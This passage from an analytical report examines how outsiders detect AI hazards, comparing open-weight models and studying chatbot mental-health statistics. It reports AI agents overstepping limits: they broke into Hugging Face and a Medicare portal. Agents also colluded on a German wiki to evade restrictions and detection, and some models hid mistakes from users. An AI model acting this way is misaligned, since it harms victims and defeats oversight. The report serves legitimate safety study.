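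Memorisation of books also carried over unevenly from open to closed models. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The results for Llama were a good reason to test the closed models, but no one could have predicted these percentages from them.

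Some findings from downloadable models may not apply to closed models at all, and a hazard that depends on great skill may not exist in any downloadable model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably better at cyber tasks than any other open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

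Training methods also differ. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did much worse than the leading US models in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. It suggests distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason. If distillation passes on some abilities better than others, two models with similar average scores could still pose different hazards.

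The software around a closed model may matter as much as the model. A study of downloaded weights cannot show how often ChatGPT's filters catch a harmful answer, or which model ChatGPT uses to answer a distressed user. It can suggest a fault to look for, and outsiders can test the closed product for that fault by querying it once it is released.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an index that combines many tests of ability to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

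AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later figures and covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
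|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | July | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July | Simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch thinks its May estimate could be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. A company's open model can also be a poor substitute for its closed one. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, but gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch considers an eight-point gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

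A lag of months is short compared with the 37 years during which PCBs went unidentified. If a fault persists from one generation of models to the next, as memorisation does, researchers lose little by studying it in a slightly older model. They may find it before a stronger closed model goes on sale.

New capabilities, however, usually appear in closed models first. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare for similar abilities becoming available without the same safeguards. An outsider who has to wait for the weights will study a dangerous ability months after the closed developer's customers could first use it. The delay is longer still if the developer used the model internally before release.

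### Whether release spreads the hazard

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives criminals the same model as scientists, whereas a chemist who keeps a contaminated feather does not add to the pollution. AISI warns that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk for this reason.

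Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but not all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment detected a hazard and showed what anyone with a copy of the model could do.

The main reply is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August, and many of them sell or use open-weight models. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release. But they argue that closed models can also be breached, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.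 Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the argument about defenders is overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The reply is more convincing for software than for biology, because programmers can often fix a flaw soon after someone finds it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not a ban on open weights.

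Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that US companies publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security.

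The leading companies do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would use them for distillation. Releasing these weights would let outsiders examine the direct predecessors of current products instead of substitutes from other companies. It would add little danger where equally capable models are already available to download.

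## Incidents and public traces of AI behaviour

Testing a model shows what it can do. To learn what AI systems have already done, outsiders can look for traces the systems leave in public, much as Jensen looked for chemicals in fish and feathers. Some traces are numerous enough to count, while others come from a single incident that someone has to notice and connect to a developer.

### Text and images that outsiders can count

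Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many scientists had used a language model to write or edit their abstracts. They collected more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and looked for words that had suddenly become common. "Delves", for example, appeared more than 20 times as often in 2024 as expected from the earlier trend.

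People also wrote "delves" before ChatGPT existed, so finding the word in one abstract is only weak evidence that a language model was used. The researchers therefore compared totals for groups of telltale words. They took the share of abstracts that contained at least one of these words in 2024 and subtracted the share expected if earlier trends had continued. The difference is a minimum for the share of abstracts that language models wrote or edited, because a model can also edit an abstract without using any of the words. It was 13.5% overall and reached 40% in some groups of papers.

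The older abstracts served as an uncontaminated baseline, like the feathers in the Swedish museum. But the estimate doesn't show which company's model an author used, or whether the model corrected the grammar or invented a result. It may also become less reliable, because authors who learn that "delves" looks suspicious can delete it.

Outsiders used random sampling to estimate how many sexualised images people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results on X, where anyone could collect them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, which implies about 3 million such images in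 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

With a sample this large, chance could have shifted the total of 3 million by only about 1%. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone. The definition of "sexualised" affected the results much more. *The New York Times* counted only images of women, over nine days, and put the minimum at 1.8 million out of 4.4 million. Neither count included images that users made privately and never posted.

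Attribution was easy because Grok's own account had published the images. The next cases were harder because the developer was not visible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software and announced it on 16 July. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models and datasets. At that point, the company was still checking whether partners or customers had lost data.

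Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. It used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards of commercial models had blocked some of its requests, which contained real attack commands. It concluded that the intruder was an AI agent, based on the thousands of automated actions over a single weekend.

Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agent was behind its data breach. According to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), it suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses implied that someone was misusing a model, but the agents had come from a developer's own test.

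OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It could do this because it had records of its agents' activity. A victim sees commands arriving from rented computers, and many models can write the same commands. The chemists on the Cape Fear River had an easier task, since they could compare samples from upstream and downstream of a suspected plant.

A victim can also see only what happened on its own machines. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. Hugging Face could not have learned this, or how OpenAI had set up the test, from its own records. Even the outside researchers who later investigated at OpenAI's offices could examine the test's setup only in part.

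Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed. Freedman and Hadfield relay the company's statement that it had also spotted suspicious activity. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, says OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Both may be partly right. A timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which draws on OpenAI's report, shows that a security alert flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to evaluations and let the run continue. In early July one of the company's servers failed under the load from its agents. OpenAI thus had warning signs two weeks before the attack, when Hugging Face had none, but did not recognise them.

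After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield write that nobody detected these incidents when they happened. Hugging Face is a specialist AI company with automated monitoring, so its quick detection is weak evidence of how quickly a typical victim would notice.

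### Messages on a German wiki

On 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield warned that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents. Later that month, a few researchers found a different incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity when they came across DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. AI agents had been using it as a message board to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

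The site was an unusually good place to take a sample. It was 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so thousands of new ones stood out. It also kept a history of nearly all edits, even those on deleted pages. Von Arx and her colleagues counted about 18,000 posts and published them, with personal details removed, so that others could check the analysis.

They had several reasons to suspect OpenAI:

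- About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud computers, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- The agents worked on technical questions like those in AI companies' tests.
- Visitors with internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day.

Anyone can choose a username or rent a computer from Microsoft, so the first two clues would have been weak by themselves. The timing of the visits is stronger evidence because an impostor could hardly have arranged it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. This explanation confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's.

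The researchers had the messages but not the agents' chains of thought, which would have been better evidence of motive. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

Once the messages were public, other people could search for similar ones. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviewed the work of six individuals and groups. Many of them looked for identical strings of data, similar usernames or the same obscure questions, such as queries about cancer in Iowa. All the investigators Reuters interviewed counted more than ten additional sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx said all the estimates were incomplete.

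Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have missed, and it could also be used to estimate how many sites investigators have missed. If two people search independently and find n₁ and n₂ sites, with m sites on both lists, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. For lists of 18 and 23 sites, the estimate would be about 28 if they had 15 sites in common, but 69 if they had only six. However, the searches were not fully independent, because many investigators started from the same messages on the German wiki. Their lists would therefore overlap more than chance predicts, and the formula would give too low a total. It would also miss any group of agents that had left no similar messages.

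### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as saying that the agent reached information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

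Australian government systems did not detect this intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the access in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The email reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

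Albanese at first warned that the agent's activity might have affected three other health-related websites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later said that the agent had made only normal use of public information on those sites. Even after the notice, it took further work to distinguish an intrusion from ordinary requests to a public website.

The Hugging Face break-in caused more disturbance than the Medicare one. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted over a weekend and set off alarms. The Medicare agent took some files from an old portal that researchers regularly use. A patient attacker trying to stay hidden would presumably act more like the Medicare agent, so victims' alarms may be least useful against the most careful agents.

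### The incidents alleged by California

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of building and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times in tests. According to NPR, this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered.

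If the figure is right, outsiders missed many incidents. But it is an allegation, and The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested it. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The OpenAI statements quoted by NPR and The Vanguard neither confirm nor deny the figure.

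It is also unclear what the state counted as an incident. The complaint refers to losing control of agents during testing, while the attorney general's office calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". In Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls it one of 80 "known incidents". An agent can escape its developer's control without breaking into anyone else's computers. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. If some of the 80 incidents were confined to that infrastructure, no outsider could have found them by searching the web.

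TheWrap reports that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If this refers to Australia's Medicare portal, the complaint makes the access sound more serious than Australian ministers did. They called the portal non-sensitive and said it held aggregated data.

The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint, as The Vanguard quotes it, describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The public therefore has a count of failures without their dates or severity. It also doesn't know how many test runs there were, and 80 failures in a thousand runs would mean something different from 80 in ten million.

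OpenAI had already begun to publish more about such behaviour. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, came with six reports. Some described actions that could leave a public trace, such as uploading files to the internet or using websites to communicate. Others described models hiding mistakes from users or writing instructions for their successors, behaviour that outsiders would probably never see. CNA dates the earliest case to October 2025, almost a year before publication. It also reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package collection RubyGems, only after others made them public. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were incomplete and did not show how often its models misbehaved.

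### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents in public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It uses the term "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm, which are similar to near misses.

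These databases depend on what becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reporting to them is voluntary and that they usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought. The law does not yet fill this gap. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules.

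Most entries in an incident database begin with a news story, so the database partly reflects what journalists find interesting. A break-in at a government website gets into the news more easily than a user whose delusions grew over months of talking to a chatbot. Attention can also distort trends. After the Hugging Face attack, companies searched their logs and volunteers searched the web, and by late September 2026 they had uncovered incidents from May and June. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge in September, even though much of the activity happened months earlier.

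A rise in reports may also mean only that more people are using AI. To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of tasks agents performed, which is in the developers' usage data. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The messages on the German wiki and about 20 other sites could count as a single incident, because they seem to come from the same group of agents, or as more than 20, because each site had its own owner.

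Databases also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues divide these into three kinds: the system itself (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as malicious text on a web page) and errors in the agent's own reasoning. If an agent sends a user's private information to a stranger, a newspaper can report the leak, but an investigator needs the logs to find out whether the agent followed malicious text on a web page or misunderstood its instructions. In May 2025, anyone could see that Grok was bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, but the public learned why from xAI, which said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions.

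Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, documentation and details of an AI agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting extensive data on both accidents and near misses. Until AI has similar systems, incident databases can show that a kind of failure has occurred, but not whether it is becoming more common.

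### Whether the traces come early enough

| Case | First known activity | First public report | Days between | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 | The victim |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 | OpenAI |
| German wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 | Outside researchers |

These delays are short compared with those for pollution, but a trace is useful as a warning only if it appears before the serious harm. The Grok images did not give such a warning, because each one could injure the person in it as soon as Grok posted it. But they were so conspicuous that X restricted the image feature to paying users on 9 January, before the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published its count.

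The German wiki comes closest to an early warning. Agents first posted there seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and anyone who understood the messages in June would have known that OpenAI's agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. The site's moderator spent hours deleting the messages but apparently did not raise an alarm. Like the PCBs in Baltic fish, the evidence was available to outsiders, but nobody was looking for it. Recognising it might not have prevented the attack, since the visits from OpenAI's addresses suggest that the company had found the message board in June.

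This kind of detection may become harder. Many of the agents used OpenAI's name, and some of their messages discussed how to evade detection. If later agents choose less obvious names and busier websites, a search like Von Arx's could fail even though the hazard has grown.

Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of detecting AI systems that publish text or images on a large scale, or that enter the computers of a well-monitored organisation. They are much less likely to detect an agent that stays on its developer's machines, or harmful advice in a private conversation, because the damage may be the first public trace of either. Premise 3 therefore still largely holds for the hazards that developers can see earliest.

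## Usage data and the counting of harm in a population

When a chatbot gives someone harmful advice in private, other people may never learn of the conversation, even if the person dies. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how ill she was. The family learned of the conversations months after her death, when the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found a record of nearly 1,800 pages.

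Even such a full record cannot settle whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. The conversations may have made her worse, comforted her or made no difference, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Investigators have a better chance of answering the question for a large group of people, as they did when they linked asbestos to lung cancer.

### What investigators need

The numerator is the number of cases of a harm, and the denominator is the number of people or conversations among which they arose. Richard Doll could tell that asbestos workers had too many lung cancers because he knew how many workers he had followed and how many cases to expect among them. Chatbot investigators need the same kinds of evidence:

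| Evidence | In the asbestos studies | For chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Deaths among the workers | Medical and death records; signs of distress in the developer's logs |
| Exposure | Employment and union records | The developer's logs |
| Comparison group | The general population | Lighter users in the logs; non-users in surveys |
| Time order | Date of first exposure | Logs matched with medical histories |

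A few cases are sometimes enough to suggest a hazard. The four deaths at the Goodrich plant stood out because liver angiosarcoma is so rare. Depression, psychosis and suicide are far too common for a few cases among AI users to stand out in the same way.

Suppose one adult in 10,000 would die by suicide each year without chatbots, and using a chatbot raises that risk by 5%. A study of a million users would find about 105 deaths in a year where 100 were expected. Chance commonly shifts such a count by ten, so the researchers would not notice the extra five. Among 800 million users, the same effect would mean 4,000 extra deaths on top of 80,000, far more than chance could explain. But the extra deaths might look no different from the others, and a 5% error in the expected number could hide the effect or create a false one.

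The developer's logs cover the exposure of hundreds of millions of people, but they leave out everyone who does not use the product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can include non-users. One survey of 1,163 US adults found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. They add that non-users also have some exposure, because an algorithm may decide their insurance claims or choose what they see online.

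They also contrast AI with environmental and drug research, where governments require reporting that gives researchers independent access to data. However, companies sometimes withheld what they had to report about pollution, as DuPont did with PFOA, though the EPA could take action against DuPont for it. The AI reporting laws reviewed in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) mostly concern serious incidents. Even a complete list of incidents would give researchers only part of the numerator for a rate of harm, and the company would still hold the usage data needed for the denominator.

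### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

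Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these shares to 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of unusual attachment. The three numbers can't be added together because some users belong to more than one group.

A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total unclear. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for the year could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out the total by following accounts over time, but an outsider can't do this from the published percentage.

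The number of users has since grown, but the published shares are now dated. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. In August, NPR still used the share from the previous October to estimate that 1.35 million people showed signs of suicidal planning. By September, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Applying the old share to a billion users gives 1.5 million people, but this assumes that the new users resemble the earlier ones and that changes to the product have not affected what people tell it.

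MentalHealthBench is a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations for testing how models respond. Its mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out, so it cannot be used to update the estimates.

A company can also choose who sees its figures first. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* takes its figure from a report OpenAI gave exclusively to Axios. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have suicidal conversations. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' "intentional opacity" for much of the public's ignorance.

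### False alarms when a condition is rare

Nobody can read the messages of 800 million people, so a developer needs software to flag signs of distress. Two numbers describe how accurate such a detector is. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people that it correctly leaves alone. The chance that a flagged user is a real case also depends on how common the condition is:

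share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%. Among a million users, it would give these results:

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 700 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged | 630 | 630 |
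| Wrongly flagged | 999 | 9,993 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 6% |

Most of each detector's flags are wrong because people without signs far outnumber those with them, even though both detectors would be considered accurate in most settings. Counting the flags would give 1,629 cases with the first detector and 10,623 with the second, when there were actually 700.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates precisely. Suppose instead that 0.07% is the share of users the detector flagged. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%, the corrected number among 800 million users would be about 533,000. Lowering the specificity by 0.04 percentage points, to 99.95%, would reduce that number to about 178,000, a third as many. At 99.9%, the expected false alarms alone would exceed the number of flagged users, so the detector's specificity must be higher than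 that.

OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its numbers, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. But it did not publish the detectors' error rates with its estimates or say whether it had corrected for them, so an outsider can't tell whether 560,000 is too high or too low.

To check the detector's error rates, clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations, including ones it had not flagged. In the example, the detector misses 70 people among the roughly 998,000 it does not flag, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would on average contain fewer than one of them. Even the company that holds the conversations would therefore need clinicians to read a great many of them to measure how many cases the detector misses.

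### An estimate from public sources

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. They found no public source with complete data on the number of these cases, or even on the number of conversations that touched on suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Incident databases were little help. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's database, the researchers had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, which implied between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Almost all of these cases came from two general reports, one of which was OpenAI's own statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts.

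The researchers therefore built an estimate in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's reported weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They used the American share of those users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate US users of all chatbots. The result rose from 34 million to 243 million a week.
3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% throughout, which gave about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
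4. They multiplied by the estimated share of bad responses, which fell from 60% at the start to 8% at the end. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these figures, the total rose by two-thirds while the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The number of cases can therefore rise even as the product improves. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in this trend. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave a 59% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data were too weak to classify.

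The total of 4 million is much less reliable than the method, and probably far too high. The shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which do not represent ordinary use. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's figure for one period in 2025 applied to every chatbot over two years, so all the growth in exposure it shows comes from growth in users. The researchers point out that a constant error would cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. The trend would then still be valid, but only OpenAI and its rivals have the records to check whether the error was constant.

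### Why a correct count does not show a cause

Even if OpenAI is exactly right that 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of users in a given week, show signs of suicidal planning, many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Comparing the two percentages cannot show whether ChatGPT users are at higher or lower risk than other people. The 12.6% covers young Americans over a whole year, while OpenAI's figure covers users worldwide over one week and counts only what they tell a chatbot.

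If heavy users turned out to be more distressed than light users, there could be several explanations. Long conversations might make people worse. People in distress might talk more to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. Losing a job could cause distress and leave someone with more time to chat. A chatbot might even help most of its heavy users, who would still be distressed, but less than they would be without it.

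Knowing whether chatbot use or depression came first would rule out some of these explanations. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression. Over 12 months, researchers would track their chatbot use through self-reports and phone data, and count new episodes of depression. They would also have to account for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media and friendships. Even so, teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots before they are diagnosed, and the chatbot may change during the study.

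The developer's logs alone could not replace such a study. They show when a user first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, but not whether she had been suicidal before opening an account. If she stops writing, she may have recovered, died or moved to another chatbot. Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification, because although the developer holds most of the evidence of exposure, much of the evidence of harm is in hospitals and public registries.

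*The Wall Street Journal* counted at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Digital Trends article cautions that these links do not prove that the chatbot caused the events. The count is also hard to compare with the figure of 1.2 million people a week, because it includes only cases in which someone found the conversations and made the connection public.

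### What developers have learned from their logs

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to get closer to cause and effect by combining the company's logs with an experiment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations, without any human reading them. Each classifier was a language model given a question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

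Here the researchers studied users of a feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Signs of emotional involvement were generally more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not.

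In the experiment, researchers followed 981 people for 28 days and collected 31,857 conversations. They randomly assigned participants to different text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different instructions for using it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Voice was associated with better well-being after they controlled for how long people used ChatGPT, while longer use was associated with worse well-being.

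Because the researchers assigned versions of ChatGPT at random, they could compare their effects more fairly than with logs alone. But they did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk longer. And since everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether people would have been better off without it.

Outsiders can check part of this work, because Phang and colleagues published the questions they gave the classifiers, and anyone can try these questions on other conversations. But the researchers tested the classifiers' accuracy on a small set of OpenAI's internal examples. To protect privacy, they also did not store the text of users' conversations for the study, so another laboratory cannot repeat the count on the same conversations. The logs covered only English, and the survey appeared only on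 the website, although the voice feature had at first been available only on phones.

Anthropic has also let outsiders see a summary of how people use its chatbot. In August 2026 Transluce published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, based on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transluce used the information to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then ran over 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model versions from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

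Test prompts based on such information are closer to real use than an outsider's guesses. But multiplying the rates by OpenAI's 560,000 people still would not give the number of harmed users, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases. The companies also supplied the information under agreements with Transluce, and readers who have only the anonymised summary cannot check it against the conversations.

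OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, illustrates why usage data need a comparison group. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives that average and reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for over three hours without a break. The average gives little information about the heaviest users, whom the work with MIT had found to be the most emotionally involved. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of cases when a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Judging whether the reminders worked requires knowing how many similar chats end within five minutes without a reminder, which OpenAI could measure by withholding it from a random group of users.

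On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on tests with more than a dozen accounts, in which ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to take effect. The tests can show that alerts failed on those accounts, but counting the real parents who missed an alert would require OpenAI's records.

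## Studying population-scale harm without the developer's logs

Users can save their own conversations, and hospitals record illness independently of AI companies. Outside researchers have used both kinds of record, along with surveys and experiments, to study harms without the developer's logs.

### Conversations that users share

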